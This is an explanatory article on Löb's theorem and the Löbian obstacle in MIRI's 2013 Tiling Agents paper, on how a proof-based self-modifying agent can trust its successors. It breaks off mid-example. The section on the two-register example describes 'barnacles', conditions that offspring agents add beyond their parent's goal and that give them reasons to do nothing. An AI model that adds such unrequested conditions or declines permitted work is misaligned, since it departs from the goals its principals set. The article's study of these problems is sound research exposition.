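# The Tiling Agents Paper and the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying AI

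## Löb's theorem and the 2008 cartoon guide

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, circulated a draft titled *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The draft is about whether a reasoner that relies on proofs can approve a copy of itself. For example, a program that acts only after proving an action safe would have to prove that it is safe to switch on an exact copy of itself, which will also act only on proofs. The program can't do this by proving that whatever the copy proves is true, even though both use the same axioms and rules. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove this general statement about its own proofs.

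### Arithmetic about proofs

A *theory* is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. The theory that matters most here is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, describes PA as having the number 0, the operation of adding one, defining equations for functions such as addition and multiplication, and a principle of induction. By induction, any property φ that the language can express holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x.

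None of these axioms mentions proofs, but PA can describe them using a method Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931. Each formula and each finite list of formulas gets a code number. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and a computer can check this mechanically. So "n codes a proof of the formula with code m" is a computable relation between two numbers, and PA can prove or refute it for any particular pair. The notation □X stands for the sentence "some number codes a PA proof of X", or more briefly "X is provable". The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* notes that this is slightly misleading, because □X contains only the code number of X, not X itself.

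It is easy to confuse a statement with the claim that it is provable. Let C be the false equation 1 + 2 = 5, which is a claim about numbers. □C is a claim about proofs, namely that C can be derived from PA's axioms. □□C is the claim that □C can be derived from the same axioms. A proof of □C is different from a proof of C, and having the first does not automatically give you the second.

A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction and *sound* if everything it proves is true. A single sentence of arithmetic can express consistency, ¬□⊥, where ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity such as "0 is not equal to 0". Soundness can't be expressed this way because, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, no arithmetic formula picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. The nearest substitute is the *soundness schema*, the infinite collection of sentences □X → X ("if X is provable, then X"), one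 for each sentence X. The schema includes, for example, "If PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", which seems like a minimal thing to expect of a theory.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem came out of a narrower question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls deceptively simple. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and PA, if consistent, does not prove it. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H equivalent to its own provability. Does PA prove H or not? Nothing about H gives the answer away, since H could be true and provable or false and unprovable without any contradiction. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that H is provable. An earlier version of the four-page note dealt only with Henkin's sentence; the journal's referee suggested the general form, which is the one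 people remember:

> If PA proves □C → C, then PA proves C.

Henkin's H drops out at once, because the equivalence between H and □H includes □H → H.

The proof needs three facts about provability in PA.

- *Necessitation*: if PA proves X, then PA proves □X. A proof of X has some definite code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of X.
- *Distribution*: PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Given a proof of X → Y and a proof of X, one joins them end to end and adds Y as a last line.
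- *Internal necessitation*: PA proves □X → □□X. This is necessitation carried out inside PA, and writing it out takes about a dozen pages of tedious coding.

It also needs a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → C ("if L is provable, then C"). No formula can literally contain itself, so Löb used substitution to make L refer to itself. The construction starts with the formula "if the result of putting the number a into formula number a is provable, then C", in which a is a blank. This formula has its own code number. Putting that number in the blank produces a sentence about the result of exactly this substitution, which is the sentence itself. L can be constructed this way for any C, but constructing L does not prove it.

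Now let C be the statement 1 + 2 = 5, and suppose that PA proves □C → C. PA then proves every entry in the middle column below.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □L ↔ □(□L → C) | the equivalence that defines L, by necessitation and distribution |
| 2 | □C → C | the hypothesis |
| 3 | □(□L → C) → (□□L → □C) | distribution |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □C) | lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | internal necessitation |
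| 6 | □L → □C | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → C | lines 6 and 2 |
| 8 | □(□L → C) | line 7, by necessitation |
| 9 | □L | lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | C | lines 7 and 9 |

Through line 6, PA proves without using the hypothesis that if L is provable, then C is provable. Line 7 uses the hypothesis to replace "C is provable" with C, which gives a sentence equivalent to L. Since PA has now proved L, it also proves that L is provable, and C follows.

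So a theory that guaranteed even the single conditional "if I prove 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5" would also prove 1 + 2 = 5. Arguing that PA does not prove 1 + 2 = 5 because 1 + 2 is not 5 does not provide the guarantee, since that argument already assumes that PA proves nothing false.

### What a consistent theory cannot prove about itself

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where C is a contradiction, ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved it, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Taking C to be 1 + 2 = 5 gives the same result, because PA refutes that equation.

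By Löb's theorem, PA proves an instance of the soundness schema, "if X is provable, then X", exactly when it proves X. It proves "if 1 + 2 = 3 is provable, then 1 + 2 = 3" only because it proves 1 + 2 = 3, and a conditional follows from its conclusion. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove the instance for 1 + 2 = 5, even though that instance is true. Moving to a stronger theory, such as the usual axioms of set theory, does not help, because the argument applies to any theory whose axioms a computer can list and for which the three conditions hold. The argument can fail for a weaker theory, but such a theory also proves less. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, notes that internal necessitation may fail in Robinson arithmetic, a fragment of PA that lacks induction.

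PA can still use its own proofs. For each particular number t and sentence F, PA proves "if t codes a proof of F, then F". If t does code a proof of F, then F is a theorem and the conditional follows. If it does not, PA can prove that it does not, and the conditional holds because its "if" part is false. But PA cannot in general prove "if some number codes a proof of F, then F". Similarly, for each particular number, PA proves that it does not code a proof of 1 + 2 = 5, but PA does not prove the single sentence that no number does.

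The importance of this gap is disputed. Artemov argues that the usual reading of Gödel's second theorem is wrong because the sentence ¬□⊥ demands more than consistency in David Hilbert's original sense, which concerned only actual, finite derivations. Artemov replaces this sentence with a computable procedure that takes any number x and returns a PA proof that x does not code a contradiction, and gives a PA proof that the procedure always succeeds. Artemov concludes that this removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. The mathematics does not conflict with Gödel's, and Grobner extends it to set theory. But Grobner also states that such a procedure gives no general way to infer A from □A. The program in the opening example needs that inference because it must decide about the copy before the copy has proved anything, so Artemov's result does not reduce its difficulty.

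### The cartoon guide

Yudkowsky had noticed the connection with AI five years before the draft. On 17 August 2008 he posted *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, explaining that he and Herreshoff had doodled the theorem because they wanted to see its truth at a glance. The post mentions the connection only in a parenthesis, where Yudkowsky writes that being unable to trust the assertions of a proof system of one's own form "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs".

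The drawings, which Yudkowsky titled *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, present PA as a trusted friend. So far everything PA proves has turned out true, and people generalise from that record to "PA is always right". But generalising from experience sometimes fails and PA so far has not, so it would be better still to have PA's own proof that PA is sound. Gödel's theorem rules this out in general. The guide then asks whether PA might at least prove soundness for special cases, such as simple sums, and it is here that 1 + 2 = 5 comes in. The ten lines in the table above are the guide's ten steps, in the symbols that a commenter, Larry D'Anna, supplied under the post. (For step 9 the guide cites only step 1; as another reader pointed out, it needs step 8 as well.)

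To make L less strange, the guide compares it with the Santa Claus sentence, "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it asserts holds and its "if" part is satisfied, so Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what the sentence asserts. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. Logicians call this Curry's paradox. Löb included a version of it at the end of the 1955 note, again at the referee's suggestion, and remarked that it doesn't need the word "not".

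L avoids paradox because it is about provability in a fixed system, whereas the Santa Claus sentence is about truth. Assuming that the Santa Claus sentence is true leads directly to the conclusion that Santa Claus exists, but assuming that L is provable shows only that C is provable (□C). Getting from there to C requires □C → C, which a consistent PA never proves when C is false.

### The puzzle that 2 = 1

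The post ends with a flawed argument, given as an exercise in keeping the levels apart. It uses the deduction theorem, a standard result of logic by which, if adding a hypothesis H to a theory makes F provable, the theory without H proves H → F. The argument starts from Löb's theorem, which shows that whenever we have □C → C, we can prove C. It then applies the deduction theorem to conclude that (□C → C) → C holds for every C. Now (X → Y) → Y implies that if X is false then Y is true, because a false X makes X → Y true automatically. Substituting □C for X and C for Y gives ¬□C → C, which means that every statement without a proof is true. Since there is no proof that 2 = 1, the argument concludes that 2 = 1.

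Many commenters objected to the last line, arguing that nobody can prove within PA that 2 = 1 has no proof. That is correct about PA, but the error comes earlier, since "every unprovable statement is true" is already absurd. Yudkowsky hinted that an exact answer had to name one of the ten steps.

The argument fails at step 8. The deduction theorem requires a derivation of C in PA plus the hypothesis □C → C, and the first seven of the ten steps work in that theory. Step 7 gives □L → C, and step 8 states that □L → C is provable. But □ means provable in PA, and the derivation of step 7 used the extra hypothesis, so it shows that PA plus that hypothesis proves □L → C, not that PA alone does. Löb's theorem itself avoids this problem because it assumes that PA proves □C → C, so the derivation needs no extra hypothesis.

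Reinterpreting □ as provability in the enlarged theory does not help either. Step 8 becomes valid, but step 7 fails, because the hypothesis is about proofs in PA and no longer matches the result of step 6. No repair is possible, as the case where C is 1 + 2 = 5 shows. The hypothesis □C → C then means that PA is consistent. That statement is true, so adding it to PA does not produce a theory that proves 1 + 2 = 5.

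D'Anna and another commenter, Douglas Knight, both identified step 8. One reader complained that it was odd to locate the flaw of a bad proof in a line of a good one, when the real fault was misapplying two theorems. D'Anna thought both descriptions were right, which seems fair, since the deduction theorem does not apply and the derivation it would require fails at step 8. PA does prove □(□C → C) → □C, which is Löb's theorem stated inside PA with a box on each side, but this does not imply that unprovable statements are true.

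### Three calculators

Two days later, on 19 August 2008, Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a post called *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*. He asked why we shouldn't add the soundness schema to PA as a set of new axioms, given that PA has never proved anything false and true axioms should do no harm. The answer depends on what □ refers to in the new axioms.

If □ means "provable in PA", adding □C → C to PA as an axiom for every sentence C gives a theory that Yudkowsky calls PA+1. PA+1 is stronger than PA; for instance, it proves that PA is consistent, which PA does not. Löb's theorem does not make PA+1 inconsistent, because the new axioms cover only proofs in PA, not proofs that use the new axioms. If □ instead means "provable in this theory, including the new axioms", the result is what he calls Self-PA. Self-PA contains □C → C for its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it proves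 every C, including 1 + 2 = 5.

A reader asked how one could write down a theory whose axioms refer to the whole theory. Another replied with a construction for the simpler case of consistency. The method that produces L also produces a sentence Φ equivalent to "PA together with Φ is consistent". Adding Φ to PA gives a theory that proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem, although the inconsistency is not obvious from looking at the theory.

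Yudkowsky compares these systems to pocket calculators. PA is like an ordinary calculator, which, given 2 + 3, works out the sum and displays 5. Self-PA is like a calculator that works out what it will itself display when someone presses 2 + 3. Whatever it displays, even 54, is a correct prediction. PA+1 is like a calculator that works out what the ordinary one will display, perhaps by tracing its transistors, and also displays 5. Reasoning about a calculator is harmless as long as some calculator in the chain does the sum. The post belongs to a series on metaethics, and Yudkowsky also draws the lesson that people should not believe something merely because they believe it. He offers this as an analogy and grants that human beings are not formal systems.

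A program that reasons in PA+1 can accept in advance whatever a PA reasoner will prove. To do the same for a copy of itself, it would need the soundness schema for PA+1, which belongs to a stronger theory, PA+2. A program that reasons in PA+2 has the same problem with its own copies.

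## How the 2013 paper models self-modification and meets the obstacle

### From a talk to a draft

Yudkowsky presented the problem at the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of technology, in a talk on open problems in "Friendly AI", his term for AI that keeps goals good for people. Fallenstein (2012), in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, gives the talk's first question as how an AI can, despite Löb's theorem, replace itself with a better one that believes in as much mathematics as the original. For some time there was little else to read about the problem, and in March 2013 Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) still referred readers to the talk and Fallenstein's post for a description.

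Two workshops came in between. MIRI (2013) lists four participants for the first, from 11 to 18 November 2012: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both then at Google. The workshop's main result was a logic of probabilities that might offer a way around Löb's theorem. For the second, from 3 to 24 April 2013, MIRI planned to add eight researchers for the first nine days and then have the original four continue alone. By then the problem was nicknamed the "Löbstacle", a term Muehlhauser credits to the participant Daniel Dewey of Oxford in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, a MIRI newsletter from April 2013.

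MIRI released the draft on 6 June 2013, and a later version is dated 7 October 2013. According to the abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), technical methods can avoid the obstacle, but the paper only partly addresses "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence". The abstract also lists a decision rule for self-modifying agents that reason with probabilities as an open problem.

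### What the draft was for

Yudkowsky wanted to start from a crisp difficulty, one where a researcher can find out whether a proof goes through. He and Herreshoff do not argue that Gödel's theorem will stop anyone from building AI. In his announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), and in the discussion below it, he grants that people who manage to build a Friendly AI will by then have got past the Löbian obstacle somehow, perhaps as a side effect of other work. He also writes that the draft is very far from how a realistic AI would work. The obstacle takes up the draft's first four chapters. Later chapters cover two problems he considered deeper, one about agents that use probabilities and one about agents with limited computing power. He thought readers would hardly recognise these as problems without the earlier machinery.

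Yudkowsky compares the project to chess. Someone who can't say how a program with unlimited computing power would play perfect chess is confused about chess, and has no hope of building a program that plays with limited power. Knowing how the unlimited program would work is still a long way from being able to build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He admits that the same may not hold for self-modifying AI, and other researchers later disputed how relevant the model is to real systems.

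Yudkowsky argues that such an agent should rely on proofs because small risks add up over many changes. If each change to a program carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the program would have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand changes and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. Testing each new version on sample problems measures its average performance, so it can easily miss a rare error in the code that represents the goals. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if they are true, the thousandth proof is no riskier than the first. Yudkowsky adds that a computer chip is an unusually predictable environment, so something like proof might be practical for certain changes at certain stages of development. He doesn't claim this for the world outside the chip, where he calls first-order logic, the draft's formal language, a poor fit.

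The draft treats self-modification as a special case of building another agent. A program that rewrites its own code in effect builds a successor that shares most of that code and takes over the original's hardware. The same analysis therefore covers a program that patches itself and one that builds a second computer. In both cases the *parent* must decide whether to go ahead before the *offspring* has done anything.

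### Two registers and a proof

The draft's example has two registers, which are memory cells that each hold a number. The task is to fill them with numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12, which must be 2 and 6. Success is the goal, G, and pays $20. Leaving the registers untouched is the null outcome, ∅, and pays nothing. Any other result costs $1000.

The parent could write the numbers itself or build an offspring to do it. Each agent has a *criterion of action*, a condition that it must prove about an action before taking it. Here the condition is that the action leads to ∅ or G. Writing in the registers rules out ∅, so the offspring must prove that its two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12 before it writes them.

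The criterion includes ∅ so that the parent can approve an offspring that may find nothing, which does no harm. Without ∅, the parent would have to prove that building the offspring leads to G. It would need to show in advance that the offspring will find the right numbers and a proof that they are right, which is close to doing the job itself. Including ∅ also lets the parent approve an offspring that never acts, so the criterion tests for safety but not competence.

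To approve the offspring, the parent would like to reason as follows.

1. Suppose I build the offspring.
2. Its code lets it take an action only after it has proved that the action leads to ∅ or G.
3. So any action it takes does lead to ∅ or G.
4. If it takes no action, the registers stay untouched, which is ∅.
5. In every case the result is ∅ or G, so I may build it.

The parent can establish step 2 by reading code. The draft describes a design that makes this easier. One component suggests actions and proofs by any method, and another checks the proofs and blocks every action without a valid one. The parent has to understand only the checker. A faulty or even hostile suggester can waste time, but it can't get a bad action past the checker if the checker works and its axioms are true.

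The Löbian obstacle arises at step 3, where the parent infers that a statement is true because the offspring proved it. This inference requires the soundness schema for the offspring's theory (if that theory proves X, then X). When both agents use the same theory, by Löb's theorem the parent can prove the schema for a given X only if it can already prove X.

The numbers 3 and 5 add up to 8 but multiply to 15, so the parent can easily prove that they are wrong. But it can't prove that the offspring will never find a proof that they are right. As far as the parent's theory can show, the offspring might prove that 3 × 5 = 12, write 3 and 5 in the registers and lose $1000. This won't happen if the theory is consistent, but the theory can't prove its own consistency.

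### Three requirements

The draft sets three requirements for agents, and the obstacle depends on all of them. An agent that gave up any one could get past step 3, though with some drawback.

The *Vingean principle* says that the parent must be able to trust the offspring without knowing in advance which actions it will take. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who held that nobody can predict in detail what a mind smarter than their own will do. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection* (2016), illustrates the principle with Deep Blue. The programmers decided to run it against Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible continuations, and concluded from this that it would be trying to win. A chess program deciding whether to think for another minute is in the same position with regard to itself. It can't know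 what it will think, because then it wouldn't need the extra minute, but it has to expect the thinking to help.

In the formal model, the principle becomes a syntactic rule: the parent may make general statements about all of the offspring's actions, but may not list the actions individually. Yudkowsky explains in a comment under Fallenstein's post that a parent checking cases one by one must check every combination of the offspring's possible observations, its possible actions and the possible states of the world. An offspring with a 20-bit output has about a million possible outputs, and each further bit doubles the number. Such a parent can therefore approve only offspring far smaller than itself, but Yudkowsky was interested in an agent building one with more memory and a faster processor.

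Without this principle, the obstacle disappears. If the parent has the offspring's proof that 2 and 6 are the right numbers, it can check that proof and needs no general trust in the offspring's theory. But it also no longer needs the offspring, because it knows the numbers and could write them itself.

The *naturalistic principle* says that an agent must judge building or changing an agent by the same rule as any other action. Its own code and hardware are part of the world, and the draft gives them no special status. An agent that ignored this could use a split criterion with one clause for *external* actions, such as writing in the registers, and another for *internal* actions, which change the agent's own code:

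> An external action is acceptable if it leads to G. An internal action is acceptable if the agent will afterward take only actions that it has proved acceptable.

Under this rule the parent never has to take step 3. Before rewriting itself, it only has to show that the new code will also require proofs of acceptability, which it can do by reading the code. It relies on those proofs being correct without proving or asserting that they are. People who believe the axioms can see from outside that the system is safe, because any external action that results from a series of rewrites will have a correct proof behind it.

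The boundary between internal and external causes problems. In another comment under Fallenstein's post, Yudkowsky writes that he and Herreshoff had considered several schemes that treat "modify self" as a special kind of decision, and that all of them failed in the same way. If the agent built a copy of itself out of transistors on the table in front of it, the copy would be an external object and would not get the special treatment, even if it was identical to the agent. Plugging in a new processor causes similar confusion, since the processor starts outside the boundary and ends up inside. The boundary is also a weak safeguard, because an agent forbidden to make some internal change could build an external device that makes the change for it. And an agent with two rules no longer chooses all of its actions by their consequences, which was the attraction of the original criterion.

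Under the *tiling principle*, an agent should be able to approve offspring that are built and justified in the same way as itself, and those offspring should be able to do the same, like a floor pattern that repeats without end. Most changes to a program leave most of it alone, so it would be strange if an agent could approve a completely new design but not a copy of itself with one faulty line corrected.

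The pattern is supposed to include the goals, but the criterion doesn't fully guarantee this. The parent checks only that the offspring's actions lead to ∅ or G. Suppose an offspring will write 2 and 6 only if it can also print its own name. It passes the check because everything it does leads to ∅ or G, even though printing names wasn't part of the parent's goal. This offspring will require the same of its own offspring, which may add another condition. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call these added conditions *barnacles*. They can accumulate over generations, and each one gives the agents another reason to do nothing, which the criterion also permits.

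### A chain that runs out

An agent could give up tiling and build offspring that use a weaker theory than its own. In the series T, T+1, T+2 and so on, each theory adds the soundness schema for the one before, as PA+1 does for PA. The parent has to cover all of the offspring's actions at once, so the schema has to take a general form: for every number n, if the earlier theory proves that n has some property, then n has it. A parent that uses T+2 can complete step 3 for an offspring that uses T+1, and that offspring can do the same for one that uses T. The agent that uses T can still write 2 and 6 in the registers, but it can't approve another agent that chooses its actions by proofs in T.

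Fallenstein turned this into a game. The player starts with a score of 1, and in each round the opponent presents a computer program. The player may take the winnings, self-destruct and lose everything, or double the score by accepting the program, which then makes the player's next move. A program is safe to accept if it won't self-destruct and won't accept another program that leads to self-destruction later. AI(n) is a player that doubles only when it can prove in PA+n that the program is safe, and otherwise takes the winnings.

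AI(7) accepts AI(6), because PA+7 includes the assumption that whatever PA+6 proves is true. It doesn't accept another AI(7). If the opponent presents AI(6), AI(5) and so on down to AI(0), the score doubles seven times and reaches 128. AI(0) is then in charge and, in Fallenstein's words, "has run out of math to believe in". It takes the winnings instead of accepting another copy of AI(0), even though the copy is safe.

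Starting at a higher level delays the end but doesn't prevent it, even if that level is infinite. Mathematicians extend the counting numbers with *ordinals*. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. T+ω contains the soundness schemas for all the finite levels, so a parent that uses it can trust an offspring at any finite level. But the offspring must be at a particular level, say a billion, and at most a billion more generations can follow it. A parent at ω + 5 could first go down five steps to ω, but would then face the same choice. The same happens with every ordinal, however large, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends.

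The draft uses *Goodstein sequences* to show that the later agents lose ordinary mathematics, as well as exotic statements about consistency that might seem to matter little for practical work. Such a sequence starts from any whole number, written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 by 3 and subtracts 1. The result is written in powers of 3, the next step replaces every 3 by 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. From 3 the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4, which is 2², the first step gives 3³ − 1 = 26, and the sequence continues with 41, 60 and 83. It keeps growing for an extremely long time but eventually falls to 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

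Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, whatever its starting number. The proof replaces the changing base with ω, which turns the sequence into a descending sequence of ordinals. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA can't prove Goodstein's theorem. PA can prove it for each starting number separately, and can prove that such a proof exists for each one. But concluding from this that all the sequences reach 0 requires the assumption that those proofs are correct, which PA lacks. PA+1 includes that assumption, so it can prove the theorem.

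An agent that uses PA+1 can therefore prove that a program for computing Goodstein sequences will finish, whatever number it starts from. If the agent hands over to an offspring that uses PA, the offspring can't prove this and will have to refuse any action that only this fact would justify.

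## Attempts to get round the obstacle within logic, 2012 to 2013

Agents can get past the Löbian obstacle by handing over to mathematically weaker successors, but each generation can prove less than the last, and eventually the agents can't hand over at all. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for theories that would do better, and their draft sets four tests for such a theory.

- *Unending trust.* Each agent can approve an offspring that chooses its own actions, without end, and no agent in the line uses a theory weaker than some fixed one, such as PA.
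- *From each case to all cases.* An agent that proves "for every n, I can prove φ(n)" can also prove "for every n, φ(n)". PA fails this test on Goodstein's theorem.
- *Self-approval.* An agent can approve its own program as it stands. An agent with a strict safety rule that fails this test may conclude that it must shut itself down, because it can't prove that it will be safe to keep running.
- *Outside proofs.* An agent can rely on a proof that another machine found just as it relies on its own.

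The test of outside proofs also applies to an agent's own past work. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a later MIRI workshop, describes an agent short of memory that proves a difficult statement X and writes X in a notebook. When it reads the note a week later, it can work out that it must have proved X, which gives it □X. But it can't get from □X to X, so it has to prove X again.

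In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver showed that no useful theory can pass the test about cases as it stands. Let φ(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in the agent's own theory. The following reasoning works within the theory for any n. If n does not encode such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so φ(n) is provable. If n does encode one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). The theory therefore proves that every φ(n) is provable. If it could then infer "for every n, φ(n)", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. At best, an agent can pass a weaker version of the test, for example one in which the offspring's theory proves the separate cases.

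### An endless chain that collapses

The descending chain ends because it has a weakest theory at the bottom, so one might try a chain with no bottom. Say that one theory *trusts* another if it contains the other's soundness schema. Let T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on be theories that each contain PA and trust the next:

> Tₙ = PA + "if Tₙ₊₁ proves X, then X", for every sentence X.

An agent that uses T₀ could build one that uses T₁, and so on forever. No theory in the chain proves its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not apply directly. All the theories have the same form, so no agent seems to lose anything by handing over to its successor.

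Unfortunately, every theory in the chain is inconsistent. To prove this, we let σ be the sentence "at least one theory in the chain is consistent" and reason in PA + σ.

1. By σ, some theory Tₙ is consistent.
2. Tₙ contains PA. It also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because its axioms include "if Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". So Tₙ proves σ.
3. Tₙ therefore proves everything that PA + σ proves. Since Tₙ is consistent, so is PA + σ.
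4. PA + σ has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.
5. Since adding σ to PA leads to a contradiction, PA proves that σ is false. No theory in the chain is consistent.

At MIRI's December 2013 workshop, Will Sawin and Fallenstein found another proof, which Nisan Stiennon wrote up in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. The definition of the chain is circular, since each theory refers to a later one, but they show that it has exactly one solution. A chain in which every theory contains 0 = 1 is a solution, because an inconsistent Tₙ₊₁ proves every X, and the axioms of Tₙ then give every X too. Since there is only one solution, every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

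### Herreshoff's conditional chain

Herreshoff's repair attacks step 2. PA + σ doesn't know which theory is the consistent one, so it has to know that every theory in the chain trusts the next. Herreshoff removed this general knowledge but kept each particular case, by attaching a condition ψ(n) to the trust:

> Tₙ = PA + "if ψ(n), then, if Tₙ₊₁ proves X, then X", for every X.

Here ψ(n) means that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory, which are far stronger than PA. PA can prove ψ(7), so T₇ satisfies its condition and trusts T₈. If ZF is consistent, the same works for every other number. But PA can't prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. This gap between proving each case and proving all cases was a defect in PA's handling of Goodstein sequences, but here it protects the chain.

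A short argument shows that the chain is consistent if ZF is. Fallenstein uses it for a closely related chain in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note from the December 2013 workshop. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent and that 100 is the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. Then ψ(100) is false, so the extra axioms of T₁₀₀ have no effect and T₁₀₀ is equivalent to PA. T₉₉ trusts T₁₀₀, so it is equivalent to PA+1. Likewise, T₉₈ is equivalent to PA+2, and T₀ to PA+100. ZF can prove that all of these theories are sound, and the same holds for any number in place of 100. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

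If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF would prove that it is, since the derivation of a contradiction can be checked line by line. ZF would then also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too, and so are the later theories, since T₀ proves everything they prove.

The drawback is that T₀ proves a false statement, that ZF is inconsistent. Suppose we add the axiom "ZF is consistent" to every theory in the chain. All the conditions then hold, which brings back the unconditional chain and its contradiction. A theory that becomes inconsistent when we add this axiom must already prove the axiom's negation. An agent that uses T₀ will therefore prove, for instance, that a program searching for a contradiction in ZF will eventually finish, although the program will run forever. In effect, the agent believes its chain is an ordinary descending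 one that stops at ZF's first contradiction. Since there is no such contradiction, the chain never stops, and no agent in it uses a theory weaker than PA.

The chain also fails the test of self-approval, because an agent that uses T₇ can approve one that uses T₈ but not another that uses T₇. The change from T₇ to T₈ is tiny, but *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls it undesirable that such an agent wants to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code.

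### A version without the false belief

Fallenstein's note describes a chain, worked out with Christiano, in which each theory assumes less about the next:

> Tₙ = PA + "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

If ZF is consistent, all of these axioms are true, so the theories are sound and the false belief disappears. Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for goals of the form "X never happens", provided that a calculation can settle whether X has happened by any given time. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved "the offspring never writes wrong numbers" and this was false. The offspring would then write wrong numbers at some particular time, and Tₙ₊₁ could prove this by calculation, which would make it inconsistent. So if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, any statement of this kind that it proves is true. Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of such a goal.

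Some goals about quantities also fit. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares consider an agent that adds up rewards over time, giving later rewards less and less weight. If the rewards are computable, "this plan earns at least as much in total as the default" is equivalent to a statement about all finite stretches of time, and a calculation can check each stretch.

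The agents do lose something in each generation, because T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent and T₁ can't prove this about itself. But the loss is limited, because logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, which here can only fall or stay the same from one generation to the next. An ordinal can't keep falling forever, so from some generation on, all the theories have the same strength by this measure.

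Logicians still study such chains. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) studies chains in which each theory proves that the next is *n-consistent*, a form of consistency that gets stronger as n increases. Whether such a chain exists depends on n, on how complex its definition is allowed to be, and even on how one encodes it in arithmetic.

### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's own approach, *parametric polymorphism*, began with the doubling game of August 2012. It uses a single theory for all generations, with an unknown number K in its axioms. The name comes from programming, where a polymorphic function works on many types of data. Similarly, the theory can be read as any of the levels PA+1, PA+2 and so on, depending on the value of K.

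In the first version, the new axioms had the form "if PA+K proves C, then C". The program accepted another program if it could prove that the other was safe for K steps, and Fallenstein argued that it would accept itself. A discussion with a commenter under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* revealed a gap in the argument. At one step, the argument replaced K with K − 1 inside a quoted sentence. This substitution works only with definite numbers, such as 6, and the theory doesn't determine the value of K − 1.

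The second attempt, *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, builds the substitution into the axioms. This still did not quite work, because each axiom covered only a single sentence, and the program had to reason about every program it might accept. The version in the draft allows for such general statements and writes κ for the unknown number:

> If κ > 0 and this theory proves X, then X holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

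"This theory" includes the new axioms, and the same kind of self-reference made Self-PA inconsistent. Here, though, the theory can be proved sound by induction, whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the new axioms are trivially true. Now suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is 5, and that the theory proves X. Then X is true when κ is 5. When κ is 6, κ − 1 is 5, so X with κ − 1 in place of κ is true, and therefore so is the new axiom for X. The same argument works from each number to the next.

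For example, suppose three generations of agents share the theory and fill the two registers. Each agent acts only after proving that its action is safe for κ steps, meaning that no agent writes wrong numbers during those steps, which include the action itself.

- The child proves that 2 and 6 add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Writing them is therefore safe for any number of steps, including κ.
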